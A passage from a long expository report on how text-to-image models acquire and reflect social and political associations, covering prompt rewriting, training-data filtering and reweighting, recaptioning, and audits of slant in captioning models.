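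A single adjective can add an association. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* examined 2,060 pictures of people from 206 countries cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing soccer or working on a laptop. DALL-E 3 made half of the pictures and Google's Gemini 3 Pro made the rest. People wore traditional clothes in 28.4% of all the pictures and in 70.4% of those showing people from the Middle East and North Africa. Some pictures showed people playing soccer in clothes that would make it difficult.

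DALL-E 3's revised prompts may explain why some of its pictures show traditional clothes. The word "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the revised prompts for pictures with traditional clothes, and in 16.6% of those for other pictures. Google's API didn't return revised prompts, so the comparison covers only DALL-E 3.

The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because how often the word appears depends heavily on the activity. It appeared in 88% of the revised prompts about cooking, 32% of those about coffee and 1% of those about working. Cooking and coffee pictures also had the most traditional clothes. Even if the word had no connection with clothing within any activity, it would appear in the prompts for about 39% of the pictures with traditional clothes and 22% of the rest, given how the two models' traditional pictures were spread across activities. The mix of activities could therefore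 account for roughly half of the published gap.

The word "traditional" also doesn't always refer to clothes. In one revised prompt, a Saudi couple wears "traditional Saudi Arabian attire" while preparing "a traditional Saudi dish". Counting only the phrases about clothing, separately for each activity, would give a fairer figure.

Prompt revision doesn't explain all the traditional clothes in DALL-E 3's pictures. Half of the pictures with such clothes came from revised prompts that didn't contain the word "traditional". Some of those prompts may have named a particular garment, but for the rest, the image model must have added the clothes itself.

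### Instructions that act inside the encoder

In systems such as Qwen-Image, a language model encodes the user's words under a system prompt, and it may influence the picture without writing a new prompt. Park and colleagues had the language model decode its embeddings of neutral occupation prompts into text, then compared that text with the pictures. The text and pictures agreed on demographic attributes 64% of the time.

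That figure should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If 75% of the texts and 75% of the pictures depicted men, and the two were unrelated, they would agree on gender 62.5% of the time. The decoded text is also only a probe, since several of the systems never produce such text when they make a picture.

Removing the system prompt, a more direct test of its influence, weakened the gender associations in the embeddings but hardly changed the pictures. On a scale from 0 (equal shares of every group) to 1 (the greatest possible skew), Qwen-Image went from 0.902 to 0.890 and SANA1.5 from 0.876 to 0.867. Most of the skew in these two systems must come from somewhere else, such as the language model's own training or the image generator.

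Park and colleagues' remedy, FairPro, replaces the system prompt instead of removing it. The system's own language model first identifies stereotypes the user's prompt might evoke, then writes a new instruction to keep what the user specified and vary the rest. If the prompt is "a female data engineer", the person pictured stays female, but their age and ethnicity can change. The table gives the average skew and the time needed to generate an image.

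| System | Default | No system prompt | FairPro | Time with FairPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.902 | 0.890 | 0.844 | 1.05 times as long |
| SANA1.5 | 0.876 | 0.867 | 0.790 | 1.23 times as long |

Picture-quality scores on a standard test fell by 0.003 or less. For plain occupation prompts, SANA1.5's pictures matched the text slightly less well, with a CLIP score of 0.262 instead of 0.275. The gains are largest for gender and ethnicity but leave most of the skew in place. The scale also treats equal shares as the ideal, which is only one possible baseline.

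A general instruction to be fair increased skew for occupation prompts, from 0.859 to 0.880 in Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 in SANA1.5. Rewriting the user's prompt while leaving the system prompt unchanged made little difference.

Peinl (2025), however, found in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* that rewriting prompts with a language model made pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux more varied and less biased, especially with the less advanced models. Rewriting worked less well for disability, and with elaborate prompts the results sometimes departed from what the user wanted.

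A rewriter may need to be told which stereotype to look for. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested rewriting and a method that adjusts the embedding. A combined score for bias and fit to the prompt improved by up to 9.5 points when they told the system which stereotype a prompt evoked, but by at most 2.9 points when the system had to find the stereotype in a database.

### Finding the source of an association

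Someone who finds a koala in a picture of a politician can trace it by changing one stage at a time, with many pictures at each step:

1. Read the revised prompt. If it doesn't mention a koala, the encoder or the image model supplied it.
2. If it does, draw the original prompt with revision turned off. The share of pictures with koalas shows how strong the association is without the rewriter.
3. Delete only the koala from the revised prompt and draw it again. This separates the effect of that word from the effect of a longer prompt, which the WORLDVIEW comparison could not do.
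4. If the encoder uses a system prompt, change it and keep the user's words the same.
5. Ask for the opposite, such as a politician with no animals nearby. If koalas still appear, the association is strong enough to override the text.

Dai and colleagues' results show why the last step is useful. They wrote sets of prompts for the same scene, one neutral, one specifying a stereotype and one specifying its opposite. In scenes where Qwen-Image always drew the stereotype by default, it followed 97% of the prompts for the stereotype but only 54% of those for the opposite. For "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man in every picture they sampled. They had chosen scenes in which the model already leaned towards the stereotype, so these figures don't describe prompts in general. But they do show that an image model can still draw the wrong thing when a careful rewriter has produced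 the right prompt.

The steps can also reveal that an association has more than one source. FLUX.2's British flags came partly from the image model and partly from the revised prompt, so removing them from the prompt would result in fewer flags but not eliminate them. Outsiders can't take even the first step with a system that hides its revised prompts, as xAI's now does.

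## Filtering and reweighting the training data

A developer can filter or reweight the training data to try to change the image model's own associations, which prompt rewriting does not affect. Filtering removes some image-text pairs, while reweighting keeps them but changes how much each one affects training. Models follow co-occurrence in their data fairly closely, as Girrbach and colleagues found for gender, so better data could plausibly make a large difference.

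### Four kinds of filter

A keyword filter drops a pair if the caption contains a listed word. It takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but a list that includes a slur also removes a museum caption that quotes it.

An image classifier scores each picture for content such as nudity or violence, and the developer chooses a cut-off. *MONET* (2026), which describes an open training set, uses three detectors for sexual and other unsafe content. Two of them give continuous scores, and the example pictures change gradually from harmless to explicit, so any cut-off is partly arbitrary.

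A CLIP-score filter removes pairs whose image and text seem not to match. It was not designed to detect offensive content.

The fourth method removes everything from a website or a category of websites. *Who's in and who's out?* looked up the site categories for about 400,000 pairs in DataComp, whose developers had already filtered out sexual content. About 4,100 pairs still came from sites in a category that covers pornography, extremism and violence, but only 211 of their captions were sexually explicit. Filtering out that category would have removed all of the roughly 4,100 pairs, including any with harmless pictures.

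Developers usually combine several methods. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes seven stages, including a filter for sexual, violent and other offensive material and two models that check whether web captions match their images. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) also describes an attractiveness score and a watermark detector. Most of these filters judge one image or image-caption pair at a time.

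### A slant that no single caption contains

Suppose 10,000 captions in a corpus contain the word "immigrant". Of these, 100 are hateful, and 4,000 others describe pictures of fences or detention in neutral wording, such as "Immigrants wait at a processing centre in Texas". A perfect hate filter deletes only the 100 hateful captions. The share of pictures with fences or detention then rises from 40% (4,000 of 10,000) to 40.4% (4,000 of 9,900).

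Deleting the hateful captions is still worthwhile, because no model needs to learn from them. But a model that faithfully reproduced the filtered data would draw fences slightly more often than before. The connotation comes from the number of pairs, and checking them separately gives no reason to remove any of the 4,000, since each may be accurate and inoffensive.

To halve the share to 20%, the developer would have to delete 2,525 of those 4,000 pictures, leaving 1,475 out of 7,375. Reweighting could produce the same share by counting each of the 4,000 as about 0.37 of a picture. Both methods require someone to decide that 20% is a better share than 40%, while a hate filter doesn't require a target share.

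The largest public clean-up of a caption corpus targeted illegal, private and unsafe content, not political or evaluative connotations. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse material in it. For the replacement, Re-LAION-5B, LAION (2024) reports removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and researchers, along with 399 links reported for containing children's private information. One version of Re-LAION-5B also excludes images that a classifier rated above 0.95 for unsafe content and whose text contained suspicious keywords, which removed 65 million pairs, or 1.1%. The other excludes all images rated above 0.45, a cut-off LAION chose to catch most sexual and other unsafe images, which removed 176 million pairs in total, or 3%.

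None of these steps targets political content or the tone of ordinary captions. A photograph of a burning car captioned "Baghdad, 2004" would normally stay in both versions. But the stricter version may have changed the connotations of some words. "Latina" and "Desi" often appeared beside sexual terms in LAION-400M, and this association weakens if the filter catches the pornographic pictures. Filtering individual items can therefore work when the items that create the association are themselves objectionable.

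### How a filter removed women from "a ceo"

Filters can also create an unintended skew. For DALL-E 2, released in 2022, OpenAI filtered graphic violence and sexual content out of hundreds of millions of captioned images. Its researchers trained image classifiers, starting with a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category. They set the cut-offs to catch nearly all the bad images, even if that meant losing many harmless ones, because adding a capability to a model later is easier than removing one it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's rules.

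To test the effect, the researchers trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit content, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", it drew men almost exclusively, while the unfiltered model drew more men than women.

The filters used only the images, but they also changed how often certain words appeared in the captions. Captions with the word "woman" became 14% less frequent, and those with "man" 6% less frequent. OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased.

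Those overall cuts seem too small to explain the change in the CEO pictures. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to 47.8% of their combined mentions. The filters may have removed a larger share of the pictures of women that were relevant to "ceo", or guidance may have exaggerated a small change. OpenAI published no counts of the CEO pictures, so the size of the change in them is unclear.

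The researchers then reweighted the filtered data, an idea they explain with cats and dogs. Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures of each, and a filter removes 50 of the cats and 75 of the dogs. A model trained on the remaining pictures would draw twice as many cats as dogs. Counting every dog picture twice during training restores the balance.

Real images do not come with a label for everything a filter might affect. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the full dataset or the filtered one, and used its answer to calculate a weight:

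weight = P(full | image) / P(filtered | image)

In the example, dogs make up 1/2 of the full set and 1/3 of the filtered set. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of images from each set, the probability that a dog picture came from the full set is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, so its weight is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The same calculation gives a cat picture a weight of 0.75, so each dog again counts twice as much as each cat.

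OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak because a perfect one would learn exactly which images the filter lets through and give them all the same weight, which would correct nothing. The weaker classifier detects only broad categories that filtering has made rarer, such as dogs.

After further training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples OpenAI had collected. In the weighted captions, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values. But this method only undoes the effect of the filter. The unfiltered model also drew more men than women as CEOs, and OpenAI left the problem of biases in the original data to later work. In the invented corpus, the method would bring the share of fences and detention back from 40.4% to 40%.

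For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for subjects such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this was partly to reduce the bias against drawing women. The people drawn by an early version were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI had changed much else since the previous model, so the looser filters may not explain this.

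### Who gets through a CLIP filter

Unlike OpenAI's filters, which were meant to remove certain subjects, a CLIP filter is meant only to remove pairs whose captions don't match their images, but it also changes who and what the data contains. *Who's in and who's out?* reproduced DataComp's CLIP filter on 12.8 million pairs, kept the 30% with the highest scores, and compared how often different kinds of pairs passed.

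Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. In a sample of pictures that each showed one face, face-recognition software identified 42.1% more men than women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. English captions passed 48% of the time, more often than captions in any other common language.

Stock-photo sites also had by far the highest pass rate of any category, and well-known American and British news sites had higher pass rates than those of most other countries. This could affect connotations, because if pictures of Nigeria from a London newspaper pass the filter more often than pictures from a Lagos one, how the data portrays Nigeria will depend more on what foreign editors choose to cover.

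Some stereotyped combinations also passed the filter more often. Captions with "technology" or "career" were more likely to pass if they mentioned a man than if they mentioned a woman, and the reverse was true for "queen" and "valentines". This fits CLIP's training, which tends to produce high scores for pictures and captions that went together unusually often in OpenAI's private data. A filter that keeps high scores may therefore strengthen associations that were already strong.

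The comparison cannot show that CLIP rejected pairs because of whom they described. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt text, and pairs from those websites would pass more often under any reasonable test of whether a caption matches its image. Comparing pairs from the same website would help separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, the filter changes the contents of the finished dataset in the same way.

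Selecting attractive images also changes how often captions mention different groups of people. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, studied about 1.2 billion images that LAION's aesthetic predictor had rated at least 4.5. Images were more likely to score 6.5 or higher if their captions mentioned women, Christians, Hindus or Buddhists, and less likely if their captions mentioned men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims. Among the images that scored 6.5 or higher, "woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 captions, and "gay" or "gays" appeared in 102.

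A high pass rate can still lead to unflattering associations. If the predictor keeps the pictures of women that it rates as beautiful, a model trained on them may associate women more strongly with looks. The same filter might weaken a city's association with war by removing photographs of rubble, though Taylor and colleagues did not test this.

Heavy filtering can also make a generator worse. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes an extra filter that the developers tried and then dropped. The filter kept 43% of 1.18 billion records from a recaptioned version of Re-LAION. The model trained on the remaining data produced worse images overall, and the model's score for drawing legible text fell from 0.52 to 0.12.

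### Balancing the data on purpose

The most thorough test of deliberate balancing is by Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*. They trained more than 150 CLIP-type models, most of them on a billion pairs from WebLI, a Google dataset. They distinguished two problems. Representation bias is the gap between a group's share of the data and a chosen target, such as 50% women. Association bias is the gap between how often a label, such as an occupation, occurs with a group and without it:

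association bias = | P(label | group) − P(label | not group) |

With several groups and labels, the measure is the largest of these gaps.

The method gives every pair a weight between 0 and 1. It chooses the weights so that, as far as possible, women and men appear equally often and each occupation appears equally often with both. Sampling pairs according to these weights discarded about 10% of the data in these experiments.

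In one test, the researchers trained SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, on 10 billion examples. They showed it a photograph of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. For each occupation, they measured the gap between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman. The table gives the largest gap, in percentage points.

| Source of the photographs | Original data | Balanced data | Reduction |
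|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 | 23% |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 | 12% |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 | 28% |

A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time. After balancing, it still did so about 65% of the time.

Most of the association survived, perhaps because a model can learn it indirectly. Even if the data shows equal numbers of male and female pilots, a cockpit looks like other machinery, which may appear with men elsewhere. The researchers tried to remove such links by also balancing objects such as computers and briefcases. This reduced representation bias further but made the method less effective against association bias, probably because it could not satisfy all the constraints at once. The SigLIP test included these extra objects, so balancing only the occupations might have reduced the gaps more.

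The drawbacks of balancing depended on the quality of the data. In the ordinary CLIP models, balancing improved object classification but made the models worse at matching pictures with captions. The method had removed many pictures of people, who appear in over 40% of the images in COCO, one of the matching tests. SigLIP, trained on data with better-matched captions, did not get worse at matching. It ranked the right caption for a COCO picture among its top five choices 87.1% of the time with balancing, compared with 86.0% without.

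Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also switched datasets during training to see whether the biases returned. Representation bias depended mostly on the last data the model learned from, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Association bias depended on how much of the training used balanced data, regardless of the order. A developer can therefore correct a model's overall lean towards men or women with a fairly short period of balanced training at the end, but anyone who later fine-tunes the model on skewed data can easily undo the correction. Associations take more training both to remove and to reintroduce.

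These experiments did not involve image generators, but some evidence from generators suggests that removing data has side effects and may not last. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) found that removing one category of pictures changed how models drew related words such as "mother", and that fine-tuning could restore their ability to draw that category.

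The case for curation is still good. Balancing reduced the associations in all three SigLIP tests, with no measured loss of quality, and it doesn't require guessing what users will type. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call it "impactful but insufficient", and recommend using it from the start of training and combining it with other methods.

### What balance would mean for "immigrant"

To balance gender and occupation, the researchers needed a list of groups, a list of occupations, software to recognise both, and a target. These choices are open to reasonable objection, but they are familiar. For immigration, there is no agreement on which ways of picturing it to list, or on what share of the images each should have.

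One option is to apply the same rule so that fences and detention appear no more often in pictures of immigrants than in pictures of other people. If they appear in 2% of other pictures of people, only about 120 of the invented corpus's 4,000 pictures of immigrants with fences or detention could stay, and the word would lose 39% of the captions left after the hate filter. The filtered data would also be inaccurate, since immigrants do encounter border fences more often than most people. Few people would want to remove the association completely, but they would disagree about how strong it should be. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues leave open which associations are acceptable.

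A developer could instead give equal weight to left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers, which avoids having to label every picture. But this only averages the two sides' coverage, and both cover immigration mainly when it is news. If 30% of the left's immigration pictures and 50% of the right's showed fences or detention, 40% of an equal mix would still show them. American labels for left and right also don't fit newspapers in most other countries.

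Balancing genres looks more promising to me for this reason. Suppose 5,000 of the 9,900 remaining pictures come from news sites, and 3,500 of those show fences or detention, compared with 500 of the 4,900 from elsewhere. Counting each news picture as half would lower the overall share of pictures showing fences or detention from 40% to 30%. Removing the news sites would lower it to 10%, but would also remove many pictures of politicians and historical events from the training data. The developer still has to choose the weight, but doesn't have to decide whether any picture is pro- or anti-immigration.

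A large change in the data might have a smaller effect on the generated pictures. If fences and detention appear in 2% of pictures in general, the idealised formula for guidance predicts them in 96% of generated pictures at a strength of 2. Halving their share of the training data from 40% to 20% would lower that only to 75%. Real models follow the formula only loosely, so a developer would need to test the reweighted model at several strengths.

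Some developers already rebalance their data for other reasons. *WeLM-Image* (2026), from Tencent's WeChat, describes starting with about 600 million images and using a list of named concepts and groups of similar-looking images to cover more subjects evenly. Adding pictures for a rare word doesn't change its connotation if the new pictures resemble the old ones. If 40% of the pictures of immigrants show fences, doubling the number of pictures could leave that share unchanged. The groups of similar images might help more. Border fences could form one large group, and a developer who drew fewer pictures from it would weaken the association without having to label it as political.

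## Replacing web captions with machine-written ones

Unlike filtering and reweighting, recaptioning changes the captions themselves, usually by having a vision-language model write a new description of each image. The new caption need not repeat a headline's hostility or a shop's praise, so recaptioning could remove some connotations from the training data. But developers adopted it to make image generators follow prompts more closely, and most of their measurements concern that.

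### How a captioner is made

In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues explain how OpenAI recaptioned the training data for DALL-E 3. Web captions usually name the main subject but omit the background, colours and number of objects, and some are advertisements. The alt text for one picture of a bathtub gives only the address of a plumbing shop.

OpenAI's captioner is a language model that also receives CLIP's embedding of the image. It writes a caption one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). In simplified form, training maximises

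L = Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁, F(i))

where tⱼ is the jth token of the real caption and F(i) is the embedding of image i. After training on web pairs, the captioner left out most details, as web captions do. The researchers therefore made two specialised versions, each with a small set of new examples. One learned from short captions about the main subject, and the other from long descriptions of the surroundings, style, colours and any visible text.

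For the bathtub, the short caption was "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor". The long caption described the bathroom as "luxurious" and its ambiance as "serene and relaxing". The shop's address is gone, but the long caption still reads like an advertisement, so a machine-written caption can evidently carry an evaluation too.

At Google, Segalis, Valevski and colleagues (2023), in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, applied a similar method, called RECAP, to Stable Diffusion:

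1. People wrote a short and a long caption for each of 100 images, and the researchers used these to fine-tune PaLI, a Google captioning model.
2. PaLI wrote new captions for 10 million LAION photos.
3. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 further on those photos, with an equal mix of short and long captions.

In *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (2024), Li, Tu and colleagues recaptioned all of DataComp-1B, a filtered set of about 1.3 billion web images. Their captioner received only the image and a request for a detailed description. The new captions are about five times as long as the old ones but lose some information. For example, "Western Kingbird" became a description of a small grey and yellow bird on a branch, without the species name.

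Many developers keep some of the web text. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used 95% machine-written captions and 5% web captions, choosing between them at random each time the model saw an image. Betker and colleagues included the web captions to stop the generator from depending on the captioner's habits, such as starting every caption with "a". *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes an even split. Keeping web text also helped when Li and colleagues trained CLIP-type models. Using only machine-written captions cut accuracy at naming the object in a photograph from 69.7% to 36.0%, while keeping a tenth of the web captions raised it to 58.4%.

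### How much better the models follow prompts

A version of GPT-4 judged 70.4% of DALL-E 3's pictures correct on DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, compared with 49.0% of DALL-E 2's. OpenAI had also improved many other parts of the model, and Betker and colleagues warn against crediting the machine-written captions alone.

RECAP gives better evidence because the researchers also trained a control model on the same photos with their original alt text. Human raters then judged whether each picture followed its prompt:

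| Model | Ordinary prompts from COCO | DrawBench |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 29.3% | 15.6% |
| Trained further with alt text | 33.4% | 13.2% |
| Trained further with new captions | 48.1% | 22.1% |

Extra training on the photos helped little on COCO and not at all on DrawBench, so most of the gain came from the captions. In one example, the prompt asked for a pizza near a pineapple. The original model put the pineapple on the pizza, as pictures of the two usually do, while the recaptioned model put it beside the pizza. If this carries over to the connotations of political subjects, a recaptioned model should be better at drawing an immigrant in a kitchen when a prompt asks for one.

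The benefit is less clear for short prompts. Li and colleagues compared an image generator trained only on machine-written captions with one trained only on web captions. With long, detailed prompts, the first had a higher average CLIP score (32.5 versus 29.3). With plain COCO captions as prompts, its score was only slightly higher (29.2 versus 28.9), and its pictures resembled real photographs less closely on a standard measure.

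Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, found the same weakness in a recent open model. Training on long captions made it stronger overall but worse at short prompts, unless a language model expanded those prompts first. Loaded pictures are mostly a problem with short prompts, so if a system needs a language model to expand "an immigrant", that model may determine the setting in which the immigrant appears.

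### Captioners that read the web page

Some captioners also receive the original text. In *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance*, Stone, Soltau and colleagues (2024) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to recaption a billion images. They gave the model each image's alt text and the title of its web page, and asked it to describe the image using both "as a guide", without making things up.

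The web text supplies names that a picture may not show. With it, Gemini could identify a cricket ground as the VCA Stadium in Nagpur. Captions written with the web text also worked better as training data. Stone and colleagues trained models to find the right image for a caption, and on COCO these models succeeded 39.2% of the time when the captioner had the web text and 31.5% when it did not. Developers therefore have a good reason to include the text. But a page title such as "Border invasion" would reach the captioner in the same way as the name of a stadium. The instruction to describe only what is certain might remove the word "invasion", but Stone and colleagues did not measure how often slanted wording survived.

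*Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes an image generator whose developers use CLIP scores to decide how to handle each web caption. They keep captions that match their images very well and replace those that match badly. For scores between 0.30 and 0.65, a model writes a new caption from both the image and the original text.

This rule could let false or hostile text through. In Birhane and colleagues' test with a portrait of Barack Obama, the accurate caption scored below 0.3 and the false one about Kenya scored above it. If the CLIP model in this system scored them similarly, the system would discard the accurate caption and use the false one to guide the rewrite. But the developers treat web text as context rather than fact, so the new caption might still leave out the falsehood.

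Even a captioner that never receives the alt text can copy words printed in the picture into the new caption, such as a slogan on a placard or a joke across a meme. OpenAI took care to make its captioner include prominent words so that DALL-E 3 could draw text. These words may do less harm than a hostile headline used as a caption if the new caption makes clear that they appear in the picture.

### What "immigrant" evokes after recaptioning

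Suppose a website captions a photograph "Illegal immigrants swarm the border", and a captioner that receives only the image replaces this with "people walking beside a fence". The new caption removes the hostility, but it also removes the word "immigrants", because a photograph cannot show a person's legal status. The text-to-image model therefore learns nothing about immigrants from this image and caption.

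How recaptioning affects the word depends on what happens to its other captions. In the invented corpus used earlier, 10,000 captions contain "immigrant", and 4,000 of their pictures show fences or detention. The table shows the average number of captions containing the word in one training pass through those pictures, under different kinds of recaptioning.

| Training captions | Captions with "immigrant" | Share showing fences or detention |
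|---|---|---|
| Web captions only | 10,000 | 40% |
| 95% new captions, which never use the word | 500 | 40% |
| 95% new captions, which use the word for a tenth of the fence and detention pictures | 880 | 66% |
| New captions only, based partly on alt text and always keeping the word | 10,000 | 40% |
| New captions only, which never use the word | 0 | Nothing to count |

In the second row, the word "immigrant" becomes twenty times rarer, but its association with fences is as strong as before, because mixing captions at random removes the word from pictures of kitchens and fences at the same rate.

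The result in the third row is worse than with no recaptioning. A captioner might reasonably describe people at a border fence as immigrants, but nothing in a picture of a woman cooking dinner would suggest the word. If it does so for 400 of the 4,000 fence and detention pictures, the image model trains on about 380 new captions and 500 web captions that use the word. Of those 880 captions, 580, or about 66%, go with fences or detention. Removing the web text entirely would raise that share to 100%.

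If no caption in the image generator's training data contains a word such as "immigrant", the word's meaning has to come from the text encoder. Recaptioning that data usually leaves the encoder unchanged. Li and colleagues' generator uses a CLIP encoder, and OpenAI's caption experiments used T5. Either encoder could already place "immigrant" near "border", and the image model would then draw whatever it had learned for similar words. Segalis and colleagues did retrain the CLIP encoder together with the image model, but they started from its pretrained weights.

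Recaptioning also cannot add pictures that nobody took or published. If news photographers mostly cover immigration at the border, better captions will not produce more pictures of immigrants at home. Some recent datasets include images made by other generators. Three of the twelve image collections behind i1 are synthetic, including some pictures from Midjourney, and these may carry the default imagery of the models that made them.

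Detailed captions could still help in a way the table does not show. If captions mention a fence whenever one is visible, captions without the word "fence" will go with pictures that have no fence. A model that learned this pattern would draw fewer fences for the prompt "an immigrant", which does not mention one. Markedness had a similar effect on the plain word "mechanic" in Seshadri and colleagues' study. But the model might not apply the pattern to a two-word prompt, because it is very unlike a fifty-word caption.

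### Gender bias and invented details

In *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024) compared the short captions that people wrote for COCO photographs with three kinds of enriched captions written with help from language models. They then trained BLIP, a captioning model, on each kind. They calculated that training on the enriched captions amplified gender bias by an average of 30.9% and increased hallucination, the mention of things not in the picture, by 59.5%.

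These averages combine quite different results. The table describes the captions that the trained models wrote for new photographs. The stereotyping score measures how much more accurately a program can guess a person's gender from these captions than from human ones.

| Training captions | Average length in tokens | Wrong gender | Stereotyping score | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
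| COCO, by people | 10.9 | 3.1% | 5.5 | 4.7% |
| CapsFusion | 15.3 | 4.2% | 6.3 | 7.2% |
| FuseCap | 42.0 | 4.8% | 17.3 | 13.2% |
| ShareGPT4V | 153.8 | 3.4% | 14.3 | 21.5% |

Much of the increase comes with length, since a caption fourteen times as long has many more chances to include a mistake. Invented objects roughly doubled as a share of all objects mentioned, from 3.1% with the COCO captions to 6.9% with ShareGPT4V, while the share of captions with an invented object more than quadrupled. CapsFusion's captions, which are only slightly longer than the human ones, stayed fairly close to them on stereotyping.

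ShareGPT4V's captions also mentioned handbags much more reliably for pictures of men than for pictures of women, while the human captions showed almost no difference. This could be a machine version of markedness, if the captions tend to mention a handbag when it is unexpected. A model trained on such captions might learn to connect the word "handbag" with men, even though the photographs show no such pattern.

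The results of this comparison show that machine-written captions are not neutral descriptions. The human captions came from paid annotators who described what they saw, and alt text is much less careful, so the results do not establish that recaptioning a web dataset makes it more biased.

### Political slant in captioning models

In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, seven of them Chinese, with 200 images on ten subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as Xinjiang, Taiwan and the protests in Hong Kong. Across 21,708 trials, 10.9% of the responses favoured the Chinese government's account of the subject. The share was 8.8% when the prompt was a neutral request to describe the image, which is the closest to captioning.

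The most common technique was to substitute a harmless description. One model labelled a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing a "military parade", and another response described a detention centre as a place for vocational training. Such a caption would be hard to filter out, because it contains no offensive words and does not look like a refusal. A generator trained on it would also learn to associate the picture with the wrong description.

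Across all the tasks, 16.0% of responses to Chinese prompts favoured the government's account, compared with 5.9% for English prompts, and every model showed the increase. The Chinese models had a higher overall rate than the other two, but with only nine models this difference was not statistically significant.

These percentages are approximate because two language models assigned the labels. When three human experts labelled 200 of the responses, their agreement about framing was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect. The main automatic judge found fewer than half of the cases that most of the experts had identified, so the real rates may be higher. The rates would be much lower for ordinary web images, since the researchers chose most of the pictures because they were sensitive.

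The audit is relevant to current image generators because developers use the same families of models as captioners. Zeng and colleagues captioned i1's 168 million training images with a Qwen3-VL model. A smaller version of Qwen3-VL favoured the government's account in 21.4% of the audit's trials. Those trials included Chinese prompts and questions without images, whereas i1's captioner received an English prompt to describe each image. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many of i1's captions are slanted, but it is a reason to check those of Chinese political subjects.

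Omissions were far more common than favourable framing. In 84.7% of all trials, the response left out or misstated something that Yang and colleagues considered essential, and most of these failures were omissions. The caption "people walking beside a fence" would probably fail by that standard, because it does not say who the people are or why they are there. A developer who wants plain captions might consider the same omission a success. Leaving out context can remove a hostile label, but it can also remove the fact that a massacre took place.

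Models can also take a stance on Western subjects. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) asked six models neutral questions about pictures on 19 topics, including ethnic groups, company brands, feminism and climate change. They collected ten answers per model for each picture and question, and grouped the answers by meaning. They then scored how uniform a model's answers were and how far they differed from the other models' answers, and multiplied the two scores. They flagged a case for review if the result was at least 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

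This produced 142 cases (1.2% of the total), of which reviewers confirmed 137. InternVL2's outputs expressed the same pro-feminist position whatever the question, and LLaVA-NeXT's described McDonald's in terms of exploited workers and damage to health. The problem was much more common in some models than in others, with LLaVA-NeXT accounting for 84 of the 142 cases.

Liao and colleagues used generated pictures for most topics, but the McDonald's result also appeared, more weakly, with 50 real photographs. A bigger limitation is that the method detects only differences between models. If all six described capitalism with the same slant, the method would miss it, and a slant shared by every available captioner would be the hardest for a developer to avoid.

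The researchers also tested how easily they could give a model a stance. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on 100 negative examples about a company or product and 100 balanced examples on other subjects. On average, negative answers about the target rose from 7% to 85%, while answers about other companies hardly changed. RECAP's captioner learned its style from only 100 images, and whoever writes such a small set could strongly influence millions of captions. RECAP's human writers were asked for plain descriptions, and nothing suggests that those descriptions were slanted.

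### No direct test on political prompts

Hirota and colleagues measured captions, and the two political audits measured answers about images. None of these studies trained an image generator on the text and examined the images it produced.

There is some evidence that an image model picks up the faults of the captioner used to train it. OpenAI's captioner was unreliable at describing where objects were and sometimes made up the species of a plant or bird. Betker and colleagues report that DALL-E 3 was also unreliable at placing objects and drawing particular species. They attribute both problems to the captions, but they did not train a model on corrected captions to check.

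Other evidence suggests that much of a captioner's style does not carry over into generated images. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026), a program correctly identified which model had written a caption 99.70% of the time. When an image generator drew pictures from those captions, a second program could not reliably identify the captioner behind each picture. But this experiment used the captions to prompt an existing generator, not to train a new one. It could also miss a modest political slant. If one captioner led to fences in 45% of pictures and another in 40%, a program could hardly identify the captioner from a single picture.

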